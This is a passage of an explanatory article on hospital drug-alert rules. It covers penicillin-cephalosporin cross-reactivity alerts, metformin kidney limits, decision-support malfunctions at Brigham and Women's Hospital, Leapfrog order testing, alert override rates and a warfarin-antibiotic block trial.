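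| New antibiotic allergy within 30 days | 1.02 | 0.93–1.12 |
| Treatment failure within 30 days | 1.02 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Death from any cause | 1.03 | 0.94–1.13 |
| Days in hospital | 1.04 | 0.99–1.10 |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 1.02 | 0.84–1.22 |
| New MRSA infection | 0.87 | 0.75–1.00 |
| New VRE infection | 0.82 | 0.55–1.22 |

*C. difficile* is a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment, and MRSA and VRE are bacteria that resist common antibiotics. None of the differences was statistically significant, including the difference in anaphylaxis, a sudden and sometimes fatal allergic reaction.

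That is reassuring about harm, but it also means the study did not show the health benefits people expected from better antibiotics. Macy and colleagues say that most of the intervals include a 10% change in either direction, and that unmeasured differences between the groups could have affected the results.

A benefit would also have been hard to detect, and a moderate harm could have been missed, because only about 8 in 100 courses changed. If getting a cephalosporin halved the risk of *C. difficile* in those courses, the rate among all labelled patients would fall by only about 4%, well inside the interval of 0.84 to 1.22.

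### Patients with a history of anaphylaxis

The Kaiser study counted any allergy entry, including mild rashes. Zimmer, Zagari and colleagues (2026), in *Cephalosporin use and patient outcomes following removal of penicillin–cephalosporin cross-reactivity alerts*, looked only at patients with more worrying histories. Three hospitals in Rochester, New York, had removed the warning in July 2023 for all patients, however bad the earlier reaction. The researchers reviewed 118 patients from before the change and 117 from after it, all of whom needed an antibiotic for a purpose where a cephalosporin is the first choice. They sorted the patients into three groups:

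- **Intermediate risk:** anaphylaxis or a similar immediate reaction more than five years earlier.
- **High risk:** such a reaction, or a positive skin test, within the past five years.
- **Severe risk:** a dangerous delayed reaction, such as Stevens–Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels, or immune damage to an organ.

Cephalosporin use rose from 27.1% to 66.7% of patients, and nobody had an allergic reaction to one. Only 78 patients took a cephalosporin after the change, so the result is compatible with a true reaction rate of up to about 4%. The study had no control group, and the hospitals updated their guidelines and trained staff at the same time, so the alert may not account for all of the rise.

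The study provides no evidence about what happened to severe-risk patients after the change, because it included five before the change and none after. In the commentary *Reducing Alert Fatigue, Improving Patient Care*, Cluck notes that cephalosporin use did not increase among severe-risk patients. This doesn't show that doctors avoided the drugs, since the later group had no such patients. The old rule wrongly blocked many people, but the new one may allow a few dangerous prescriptions because the hospitals removed the warning for severe-risk patients too.

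Other hospitals had smaller increases. *Evaluating the Impact of Penicillin Allergy Cross-Reactivity Alert Removal on Antibiotic Prescribing* (Miller, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that cephalosporins rose from 27.8% to 37.8% of antibiotic orders for patients labelled as allergic to penicillin at Montefiore in New York. The hospital recorded one mild reaction among 4,388 patients, who received 24,643 doses.

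Durkin and colleagues had the most disappointing result. Six hospitals around St. Louis silenced the alert for patients whose recorded reactions were not serious, but cefazolin use before surgery rose only from 33% to 39%. The trend changed significantly only when the researchers moved the start of the intervention back three months to allow for staff training. Surgical infections among labelled patients went from 2.9% to 4.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Uptake varied a lot between hospitals and specialties. Many surgeons had presumably learned the old rule long before the software began showing the alert, and kept following it after the alert was silenced.

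### What it costs to prevent one anaphylaxis

In the year after the warning was removed, Kaiser's southern region gave 349,847 courses of antibiotics to patients labelled as allergic to penicillin. If the removal moved 8.3% of those courses to cephalosporins, it affected about 29,000 courses.

A conference poster by Macy, Crawford and colleagues (2020), in *Removing the EHR warning not to use cephalosporins*, gives the rate of anaphylaxis per cephalosporin course in these patients. It went from 0.0019% to 0.0035% in the south and from 0.0048% to 0.0064% in the north. Those percentages correspond to about one case and then three in the south, and two and then three in the north. At the later southern rate, the extra courses would cause:

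29,000 × 0.000035 ≈ 1 case of anaphylaxis a year

Three cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. But even if the true rate were three times as high, the extra courses would cause only about three cases a year. The net increase should be lower, because some patients would have reacted to the alternative antibiotic.

A hard stop would have blocked more cephalosporin treatment than the soft alert did. In the year before the change, southern doctors gave patients labelled as allergic to penicillin about 58,000 courses of cephalosporins despite the warning. In the year after, they gave about 94,000. A hard stop would have blocked all 94,000 courses and prevented roughly three cases of anaphylaxis.

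The harm from withholding cephalosporins is harder to measure. Macy and colleagues found that patients labelled allergic to penicillin had a 23% higher rate of new *C. difficile* infections than other patients and a 39% higher rate of new VRE infections. Durkin and colleagues cite earlier work that found a 50% increase in surgical infections. Second-choice antibiotics probably explain part of these differences, but labelled patients may also be sicker to begin with.

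If the 50% figure is right and 3% of operations lead to an infection when patients get cefazolin, the rate with other antibiotics would be 4.5%, or 15 more infections per 1,000 operations. Giving cefazolin to these 1,000 patients would cause about 0.035 cases of anaphylaxis at the Kaiser rate. The 50% may well be too high, since in St. Louis the labelled patients had no more infections than the others before the alert was silenced. The Kaiser rate may be too low for injections, since it comes mostly from oral courses. But even if cefazolin prevented only one infection per 1,000 operations, it would prevent almost 30 infections for every case of anaphylaxis it caused at the Kaiser rate.

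A doctor deciding about one patient may weigh these risks differently. If an allergic patient collapses minutes after an injection, everyone knows what caused it and who ignored the alert. But when patients given another antibiotic develop wound infections, nobody can tell which of them would have avoided infection with cefazolin.

### Most allergy labels are wrong

All of this assumes that the penicillin allergy label is correct. About 9% of the patients in the Kaiser study had the label, but most of them could probably have taken penicillin.

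In three sources, testing confirmed fewer than one in ten penicillin allergy labels, though the share varies with who gets tested. The American allergists' academy (AAAAI) puts it at about 4% in *Cephalosporins OK when there is a claimed penicillin allergy* (2021). In a recent study, *Evaluating penicillin allergy clinical decision-making tools to enhance penicillin allergy delabeling*, 4 of 58 patients tested positive, or 6.9%. A systematic review, *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling of patients*, includes an Australian study in which 58 of 622 patients tested positive, or 9%. The Australian figure is probably the best for hospital patients because the study was much larger than the recent one and covered several centres.

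Of 1,000 patients labelled allergic to penicillin, between 40 and 90 are allergic, and the basic penicillin rule protects them. It wrongly blocks prescriptions for the other 910 to 960. The rule is good medicine and the software may enforce it perfectly, but the software checks only the label, so a proof about "allergic" patients covers everyone with the label, whether or not they are allergic.

Some allergy labels were wrong from the start, because a parent or doctor mistook an upset stomach or a viral rash for an allergy. Others were correct when recorded but are now out of date. Zimmer and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of people with a true immediate allergy to penicillin lose it within ten years. One of their patients had taken penicillins safely since the original reaction, but nobody had updated the record.

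Wrong labels also make cephalosporins look safer than they are for people with a real penicillin allergy. Most patients in a study of labelled patients were never at special risk, which may be why the rate of allergy to cefazolin is 0.6% when the penicillin allergy is self-reported and 3% when it is confirmed. Macy and colleagues had good reason to count every label, since any label triggered the warning. Their results are therefore good evidence about the warning but weaker evidence about the risk to a patient with a confirmed allergy.

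The remedy is to test people for the allergy. *Implementing PEN‐FAST for penicillin allergy delabeling in a high‐prevalence population* describes a score based on three clinical criteria from a short patient history. More than 95% of patients who score below 3 are not allergic, so doctors can test them with a supervised dose of penicillin without doing skin tests first.

### A narrower rule

Some hospitals now use rules that depend on the type of reaction. Under guidance from UCSF (2025), a university hospital in San Francisco, patients who had a severe delayed reaction get no penicillins or cephalosporins. Those who had anaphylaxis, swelling or hives can have cefazolin or ceftriaxone, and those with mild symptoms can have any cephalosporin. An American algorithm summarised by Pediatrics Board Review, a study site for doctors, is less strict about hives. It restricts cephalosporins only after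 anaphylaxis, when the patient needs a penicillin skin test before taking one with a similar side chain.

Combining the two gives a rule like this:

| What the record shows | Similar side chain | Different side chain |
|---|---|---|
| Severe delayed reaction | Block | Block |
| Anaphylaxis or positive test | Block until a skin test is negative | Allow |
| Only hives, mild rash or upset stomach | Allow | Allow |
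| No severe delayed reaction, and a negative test or a penicillin taken safely since | Allow | Allow |
| Reaction unknown | Ask; if nobody knows, choose another drug | Ask; if nobody knows, allow |

The last row is a judgement call. It leaves a small risk of missing a severe delayed reaction, but blocking every unknown case would bring back most of the old problem.

Let D stand for a severe delayed reaction, I for anaphylaxis or a positive test, N for a later negative test or a penicillin taken safely since, and S(d) for a side chain similar to that of the penicillin that caused the reaction. For patients whose reaction is known, the blocking part of the rule is:

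Cephalosporin(d) ∧ (D ∨ (I ∧ ¬N ∧ S(d))) → ¬Recommend(p, d, t)

A patient who had anaphylaxis after amoxicillin can have cefazolin, but can have cephalexin only if a skin test is negative. A negative test does not lift a restriction based on a past delayed reaction, because a skin test for immediate allergy cannot rule out a delayed one.

The old warning needed only a list of cephalosporins and a yes or no from the allergy list. This one needs:

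- the name of the penicillin that caused the reaction
- what happened, how badly, and how soon after the dose
- any allergy tests and any penicillins taken since, with dates
- a value set for each side-chain group

The value sets are easier to define than the rest of the rule. Hayes's *To give or not to give a cephalosporin in penicillin-allergic patients?* lists six cephalosporins that patients allergic to amoxicillin or ampicillin should avoid, including cephalexin, cefaclor and cefadroxil.

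The patient data that the rule needs may not be recorded. In *Impact of beta-lactam allergy labels on bone marrow transplant patients*, 64 of 66 penicillin labels lacked important details. The missing detail was nearly always the date, which the rule above mostly doesn't need, and only 7.6% of labels had no description of the reaction. But *Management of Patients with a History of Penicillin Allergy* (Alhifany, 2025) found no record of the type or severity of the reaction for 200 of 235 patients at a hospital in Riyadh. The rule would work for most patients in the first hospital, but it would put 85% of patients in the second in the "unknown" row.

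Allergists also disagree about whether the side-chain condition is worth having. AAAAI reports a later Kaiser study in which patients with a recorded allergy to ampicillin, cephalexin or cefaclor were only slightly more likely to report a new allergy to another of these drugs, an increase no larger than one would expect in people with any antibiotic allergy. It concludes that hospitals can safely remove all such warnings. But that study also relied on allergy labels, so it too included many people who were never allergic. The German *Guideline on diagnostic procedures for suspected hypersensitivity to beta-lactam antibiotics* reports that 4 of 15 patients with real immediate reactions to cefaclor or cephalexin also had a positive skin test to another cephalosporin in the same group. Keeping the condition seems sensible as long as a doctor can choose cefazolin or another drug with a different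 side chain.

A narrower rule can still remove most of the alerts. The University of Iowa limited its warnings instead of abolishing them, and Schneider, Percival and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the safety of increased outpatient cephalosporin use*, report that this cut alerts by 92%. The adverse event rate rose from 0.036% to 0.058%, which was not a significant change.

Language models may apply the narrower rule less reliably than the old one. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) presents 467 questions, some in pairs that differ in one fact about the patient. Models did well when the fact pointed to a familiar contraindication. They did worse when it should have led them to narrow or withdraw a warning, and they often acknowledged the new fact in their reasoning but kept the old answer.

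Graders can also have trouble with this. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check medical reasoning step by step, includes a worked example about a woman with a penicillin allergy and a urinary infection. It marks the step "avoid cephalexin" as an error because the claim about cross-reactivity is too general. That's fair, but cephalexin is on Hayes's list. The question doesn't say what her reaction was, and if it was anaphylaxis after amoxicillin, avoiding cephalexin would be reasonable.

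### Official sources that disagree

Authorities give different rules for a programmer to copy. The contraindications section of the American cefazolin label, as reproduced by DrugCentral, lists only allergy to cephalosporins. A drug reference on Skyscape says not to use cefazolin in patients with a history of immediate penicillin allergy, but UCSF allows it for those patients.

The texts also keep changing, and some changes add warnings. In January 2026 the European regulator, EMA (2026), called for a new warning on cefazolin about Kounis syndrome, an allergic reaction that affects the heart. The warning concerns allergy to cefazolin itself, so it does not justify bringing back the penicillin rule, but a hospital may still need to update its encoding.

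### Metformin and the kidneys

The diabetes drug metformin shows how long a regulator can take to relax a contraindication. American labels have ruled it out for some patients with kidney disease since its approval in 1995, because it can cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. Patient Care, a magazine for doctors, gives the old limits as a blood creatinine of 1.5 milligrams per decilitre for men and 1.4 for women, or an abnormal creatinine clearance.

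Doctors petitioned for a change in 2012 and 2013. On 8 April 2016, the FDA (2016) announced that patients with mild kidney impairment, and some with moderate impairment, could take metformin safely. The labels reflected this by April 2017. They now rule out metformin if the eGFR is below 30 and advise against starting it between 30 and 45. If the eGFR of a patient already taking it falls below 45, the doctor should reassess the benefits and risks.

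A hospital could not update its software just by changing a number, because the rule now uses a different measurement and depends on whether the patient already takes the drug:

Old: (Man ∧ creatinine ≥ 1.5) ∨ (Woman ∧ creatinine ≥ 1.4) → ¬Metformin

New: eGFR < 30 → ¬Metformin

New: 30 ≤ eGFR ≤ 45 ∧ ¬Already taking it → ¬Start metformin

A 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.6 has an eGFR of about 49 by a common current formula. The old rule blocks metformin for him, and the new one allows it. An 80-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.3 has an eGFR of about 42. A program that encoded only the two creatinine limits would let her start metformin, but the new label advises against starting it. The change therefore relaxed the rule for many patients, but for others the new rule is stricter than a program that checks only those limits.

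Part of the evidence for relaxing the rule came from patients whose doctors had not followed it. The FDA cites studies showing that doctors often prescribed metformin to people with mild to moderate kidney disease despite the label. If ordering systems had enforced the 1995 contraindication with hard stops, researchers would have had far fewer such patients to study, and the limits might have stayed in place longer.

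## Rules that stopped working at Brigham and Women's Hospital

Hospital software applied the penicillin and metformin rules as written, and the problem was their medical content. Other rules are medically sound and correctly programmed, but stop working because someone changes a drug code, edits the wrong rule or upgrades the surrounding software. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) traced four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. All four were in reminders, soft alerts that suggest a test or a treatment. The hospital had built its own record system, so the researchers could read the source code and question the people who maintained it.

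### A new code for amiodarone

Amiodarone controls irregular heart rhythms but often disturbs the thyroid. In *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice*, 17.3% of 1,306 patients who started long-term amiodarone had no thyroid test on record during 18 months of follow-up. Of the patients who were tested, just over a quarter developed an underactive or overactive thyroid, though doctors may have tested patients with symptoms more often.

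Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wanted patients taking amiodarone to have a yearly test of thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). Its software suggested the test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had no TSH result from the past year. The rule identified amiodarone by its internal code, 40.

1. In November 2009, someone changed the code to 7099. Nobody updated the rule.
2. Patients already taking the drug kept code 40 in their records, so their reminders continued.
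3. Patients who started the drug after the change had code 7099. None of them was due a reminder for a year, so until November 2010 there was nothing to notice.
4. The number of reminders then fell slowly, as patients with the old code came off the drug and patients with the new one took their place.
5. In February 2013, one of the researchers was demonstrating the system and picked this reminder as an example. It failed to appear for several test patients who had been on amiodarone for over a year and had never had a TSH test.

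The team corrected the rule the next day so that it looked for either code. Replacing 40 with 7099 would have made the rule miss patients who still had the old code.

A solver would have found nothing wrong with the logic at any point in those 39 months. Let V be the value set for amiodarone, which contained only the code 40. The specification is:

Code(d) ∈ V ∧ Months(p, d) ≥ 12 ∧ ¬RecentTSH(p) → Remind(p)

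No counterexample existed before November 2009 or after it. A patient with code 7099 doesn't meet the first condition, so the specification doesn't require a reminder. For the proof to cover every patient on amiodarone, one more statement has to be true:

Amiodarone(d) → Code(d) ∈ V

This stopped being true when the code changed. It depends on the drug dictionary, so examining the rule alone can't establish it. Whenever the dictionary changes, a short program can check it without a theorem prover, by listing every code for a product containing amiodarone and reporting any that V lacks.

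### An accidental edit, an upgrade and an empty drug class

After this discovery, the researchers plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts. One graph showed that reminders to give two-year-olds the lead test required by Massachusetts law had dropped abruptly in 2009, stopped, and resumed in 2011. The reminders for children aged one, three and four had continued normally.

Someone had added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status to the rule without choosing any values for them. The software treated a condition with no permitted values as false, so the rule became:

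Age 23–29 months ∧ ¬RecentLeadTest ∧ Sex ∈ ∅ ∧ Smoking ∈ ∅ → Remind

Nothing belongs to the empty set ∅, so no child could trigger the reminder. A solver could have helped here, because a search for any patient who triggers the rule would have found none, which would have proved the reminder was broken. But the formula would have had to treat an empty condition the same way the software did, and the rule's definition did not specify how.

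The team had difficulty working out what had happened. Staff kept the change log by hand, and it listed no edits since 2006. The automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes. The researchers suspect that an engineer had opened the wrong rule. Whoever later removed the two conditions didn't record that change either.

The third failure followed a software upgrade. Programmers had tidied the code that processes reminders, to stop variables in one routine from clashing with those in another. They didn't expect this to change the reminders, but the system began showing reminders for patients they didn't apply to. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy included suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol screening.

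The last rule reminded clinicians to prescribe an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, to patients with coronary artery disease who weren't taking one. It got its list of antiplatelet drugs from an outside service. After someone rebooted the service's server, a database fault made the service return an empty list. The rule then treated every patient with coronary artery disease as not taking an antiplatelet drug, including those who were.

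| Reminder | Cause | Duration | How it came to light | Effect on alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test | Drug code changed | 39 months | A demonstration | 9,774 missing |
| Lead test at age two | Accidental edit | 850 days | Graphs of alert counts | 176,708 missing |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | A few days | Users' reports | 859,182 extra |
| Antiplatelet drug | Outside drug list failed | 19 days | Users' reports | 69,592 extra |

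The researchers estimated these numbers by comparing the actual count with the one expected from normal days. They couldn't convert them into a number of patients, because the same reminder can appear several times for one person. They also didn't report whether anyone was harmed. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal review, notes that lapses linked to decision support have harmed patients elsewhere.

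The two faults that suppressed reminders lasted for years, while the two that produced extra ones lasted days or weeks. Doctors complain about a mammogram reminder for a baby, but they have no reason to notice a reminder that doesn't appear. This is worrying for hard constraints, because a rule that blocks dangerous drugs also produces nothing when it fails. The empty drug list caused extra alerts only because the rule checked for a missing drug. With the same empty list, a rule against giving two antiplatelet drugs together would have stopped working without any complaints.

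### Other hospitals, eye drops and a nasal spray

To see whether other hospitals had similar problems, the researchers surveyed a mailing list of chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. They most often mentioned software upgrades and changed codes or data fields as contributing causes. User reports had alerted 24 of them to malfunctions, while ongoing testing had alerted only 9. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The replies show that hospitals outside Boston had malfunctions too, but 93% is not a national rate, because officers who had had problems were probably more likely to reply.

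Wright, Ai and colleagues later built a taxonomy of malfunctions from several organisations and record systems (*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, 2018). The recurring causes were updated codes, software upgrades, moving rules between computing environments, and mistakes in a rule's original design or construction.

A drug's code can be current and still be the wrong one for a rule. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which a rule mishandled the way patients take a drug. Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking, and one organisation had a reminder to offer treatment to smokers who weren't getting any. The reminder's value set covered every product containing varenicline. In 2021, the FDA approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the spray was automatically added to the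 value set. Smokers who used the spray were then counted as being treated for smoking, so the reminder didn't appear. One of the researchers checked for the problem after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

Cyclosporine produced the opposite error. Transplant patients who take it by mouth need regular blood tests to check the level of the drug. An alert called for the same tests for patients using cyclosporine eye drops, even though the drops barely enter the bloodstream. Users who overrode the alert explained the problem in comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

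The amiodarone list failed because nobody updated it, and the varenicline list failed because an automatic update added the wrong product. Adding the route to every rule would not fully solve the problem. One organisation's duplicate-drug alert ignored pairs of drugs given by different routes. That is sensible for an antifungal shampoo and tablet, but it meant that a patient on an oral anticoagulant could also get an injected one without any warning. The researchers recommend searching for value sets that mix whole-body and local forms of the same drug, and having a program flag each new route for an existing drug.

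### Sound rules and incomplete records

A rule with correct logic and codes still achieves little if the patient's diagnosis isn't in the field the rule reads. Price, Davies and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in a randomised trial at eight Canadian family practices, reported in *Applying STOPP Guidelines in Primary Care Through Electronic Medical Record Decision Support*. STOPP is a list of prescriptions that are usually inappropriate for older people. Its current version has 133 criteria, according to the review *Deprescribing*. Price and colleagues turned 40 criteria from an earlier version into alerts and switched them on in half the practices for 16 weeks.

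The alerts made no measurable difference. Inappropriate prescriptions, as a share of the occasions on which a rule could have applied, rose from 4.0% to 4.1% with the alerts and from 2.6% to 2.7% without them.

Gaps in the records explain part of this. Among patients taking levothyroxine, the standard treatment for an underactive thyroid, fewer than a quarter had that diagnosis on their coded problem list. Among patients taking drugs for gout, only about a tenth had gout on the list. If a patient's asthma appears only in the doctor's notes, a rule against giving certain beta-blockers to people with asthma will never trigger for that patient. Doctors had also typed about a fifth of prescriptions as free text, which the rules couldn't process. British records had similar gaps. *Potentially inappropriate prescribing among older people in the United Kingdom* applied only 52 of the original 65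 criteria, partly because some clinical data were missing.

The trial's outcome measure missed the same errors as the alerts, because Price and colleagues generated both from the same logic. A beta-blocker prescribed to a patient with uncoded asthma triggered no alert and didn't count as an error.

Price and colleagues also argue that the measured rates were suspiciously low, since they had expected about 20%. They seem to be comparing two different measures. Published figures of that size, such as the 21% *Deprescribing* gives for older people in Irish primary care, are the share of patients with at least one inappropriate prescription. Counted per patient, the trial's baseline was about 21 inappropriate prescriptions per 100 patients in the practices that got the alerts and 13 per 100 in the others. The thyroid and gout figures are much better evidence that the records were incomplete.

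The alerts might have failed even with perfect records. They appeared in a side panel, away from the prescribing screen, and doctors said the alerts could be missed. The trial also had 8 practices instead of the planned 24, so it could have failed to detect a modest benefit.

### Counting alerts, rerunning tests and keeping old versions

The simplest defence is to count how often each alert appears and investigate sudden changes. This exposed the failure of the lead rule as soon as somebody graphed the counts. It would have worked less well for the amiodarone rule, whose alert count didn't change for a year and then fell gradually, as it might if doctors were prescribing less of the drug.

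In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025), Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues applied a version of this at the Mayo Clinic to about 1,500 alerts that interrupt the user. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and three of those had risen sharply. One of the three, a warning that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions, had jumped in April 2023. Technical staff found no fault in its logic and no change to the software. The clinic had just ended universal masking, so the practice around the rule had changed.

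That method still needs people to interpret the graphs, and the Mayo Clinic had a panel of more than 30 experts to do this. It also starts with the alerts that users override most, so it is poorly suited to finding alerts that have stopped appearing.

Regression testing means rerunning old test cases after every change, including the tests for rules that nobody meant to change. It would have caught the edit to the lead rule, but it could have missed the amiodarone fault, depending on the test patient. A saved patient whose amiodarone was recorded under code 40 would still have triggered the reminder, so the test would have passed for three years. To catch the fault, the tester would have had to enter a new amiodarone prescription from the current drug dictionary. In their 2016 paper, Wright and colleagues recommend testing in the live system and having someone other than the rule's author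 do it.

Version control is software that automatically keeps every version of a rule, with the date and the name of whoever changed it. With it, the Boston team could have restored the old lead rule immediately, without the backup tapes. Someone would still have to review the changes to catch mistakes.

Researchers are now testing automatic checks on AI systems by planting faults. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes an experiment with faults inserted into records of clinical tasks carried out by AI agents. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of language models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The benchmark's original grader caught 91%, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check, so omissions were again easy to miss. These percentages don't apply to ordinary hospital rules, but a hospital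 could use the same method by deleting a code from a copy of its own rules and measuring how long its monitoring took to detect the change.

Somebody also has to be responsible for repairs. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system whose developers can trace each error to a specific cause, such as a symptom missing from the vocabulary or a wrong rule. Clinicians correct the vocabulary and rules themselves, and they analyse the language model's extraction errors with the engineers. At Brigham and Women's, a change to the drug code broke a rule that depended on it, and the hospital had no process linking code changes to the rules they affected.

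### Dangerous orders for invented patients

A hospital can test its rules, codes and settings together by placing unsafe orders for invented patients. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals on safety, runs such a test, which almost 3,000 hospitals took in 2024. Each hospital enters 10 to 14 of these patients into its live system. A prescriber then places a set of orders, such as one for a tenfold overdose of the heart drug digoxin, and records any warnings. The score is the percentage of unsafe orders that produce a correct warning. The test also includes harmless orders, to catch hospitals that report warnings they shouldn't have received.

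The Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) gives the pass mark as 60%, so a hospital can pass while missing two in five of the dangerous orders. To meet the group's standard, hospitals must also have prescribers enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders by computer. *Fall 2024 Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade Shows Significant Progress in Patient Safety* (2024), also from the group, reports that 88.1% of hospitals met the standard.

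*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports that average scores rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) puts recent scores at about 75%, so roughly a quarter of the unsafe orders still produce no correct warning. Even among hospitals that used the same record system and the same commercial drug database, scores in 2024 ranged from 69% to 93% in one group of 17 and from 26% to 89% in another group of 16.

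Most of the variation seems to come from how hospitals set up their software. Co and colleagues ran the test on one such database, Medi-Span, with every alert switched on, and compared the result with the 2018 scores of hospitals that used it:

| Type of unsafe order | Database alone | Hospital average |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Contraindicated by a diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
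| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| All orders | 94% | 65.7% |

Two of the researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, which has an interest in showing that the product itself is sound. But *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same weak categories in 112 hospitals, which were included without regard to their drug database. Those hospitals scored 98% on allergies and 32% on diagnoses. Hospitals also have a good reason to switch some alerts off, since clinicians who see too many stop reading them, so a score of 94% with every alert on is a poor target.

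The test would have missed most of the failures described above. It checks what happens when a doctor places an order, but the amiodarone reminder was due a year later. Its invented patients already have their diagnoses and test results filled in, so a high score is little evidence that the rules work for patients whose asthma nobody coded. Hospitals usually take the test once a year, so a code that changes the following week can stay wrong until the next one. Leapfrog has also stopped scoring allergy alerts because hospitals did so well on them, so a broken value set for penicillin would not change a hospital's score.

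Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which each five-point rise in the score was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. The study compared different hospitals, and those with better software may also be safer in other ways.

The test gives the same credit for a soft alert, which the prescriber can override, as for a hard stop. The Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) recommends hard stops for absolute contraindications but warns that very few contraindications justify one. Its examples include injecting the cancer drug vincristine into the spinal canal, an error with documented cases of harm or death. For the blood thinner warfarin combined with Bactrim, a brand of the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, it recommends a soft alert.

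## A trial of a near-absolute block on warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole

The Leapfrog Group recommends a soft alert for warfarin with Bactrim, but clinicians override nearly all soft alerts, including some they should obey. In 2006, two Philadelphia hospitals tested a near-hard stop for this pair of drugs. It changed prescribing far more than the usual warning did, but the researchers ended the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

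### How often clinicians override alerts

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama saw 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023 and overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports an override rate of 98% for 850,672 medication alerts elsewhere in the same year.

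Many of these overrides were probably reasonable. In 70% of the Alabama alerts, the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Fewer than one in ten alerts involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list.

Judging whether clinicians were right to override an alert requires reading the patient's records. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022), pharmacists did this for 307 overridden alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh and judged 79% of the overrides appropriate. The sample included similar numbers of most types of alert, although about 80% of the hospitals' alerts were warnings about duplicate drugs. Weighting each type by how often clinicians overrode it raises the figure to about 87%. The pharmacists approved of 84% of overrides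 for drug interaction alerts, but only 62% and 43% for the two kinds of allergy alert.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, all of types that doctors often overrode. Only 28 (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. The doctors responded appropriately to 92.4% of the alerts, mostly by ignoring useless ones, but they also ignored 15 of the 28 relevant ones. People who see many useless warnings tend to dismiss useful ones too, a problem called alert fatigue.

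Doctors who override an alert sometimes still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of drug interaction alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. Both can be good ways to manage an interaction, and a hard stop would prevent them.

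Hospitals keep adding alerts partly because the people who approve them worry more about missing a danger than about warning too often. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) reports this explanation from committee members at Brigham and Women's Hospital. A member of the information systems staff said an alert is really good if clinicians accept it even 20% of the time.

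### Why hospitals wanted to block this combination

Doctors prescribe warfarin to people at risk of dangerous clots, such as those with mechanical heart valves. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole inhibits an enzyme that helps break down warfarin, so warfarin can build up in the blood. According to the review *Warfarin and Antibiotics*, the antibiotic may also disturb the gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting.

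NEJM Clinician summarises a study of 134,637 older people in Ontario who took warfarin long-term. Those hospitalised with upper digestive tract bleeding were nearly four times as likely as similar patients to have recently received trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Brian Strom, who led the Philadelphia trial, called the interaction "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", as quoted by Penn Medicine, the university health system that ran both hospitals.

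But some patients need both drugs. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the preferred treatment for Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly affects people with weak immune systems, and a patient with this infection may also need warfarin for a mechanical heart valve. A doctor can often give both drugs by testing the patient's clotting more frequently and lowering the warfarin dose. In drug-labeling terms, this makes the contraindication relative rather than absolute.

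### What the block did

The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to a block group or a control group. Whenever a clinician in the block group ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together, a window appeared with a message that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get past the block by entering "prevention of Pneumocystis pneumonia" as the reason for the antibiotic or by phoning the pharmacist. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the interaction, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

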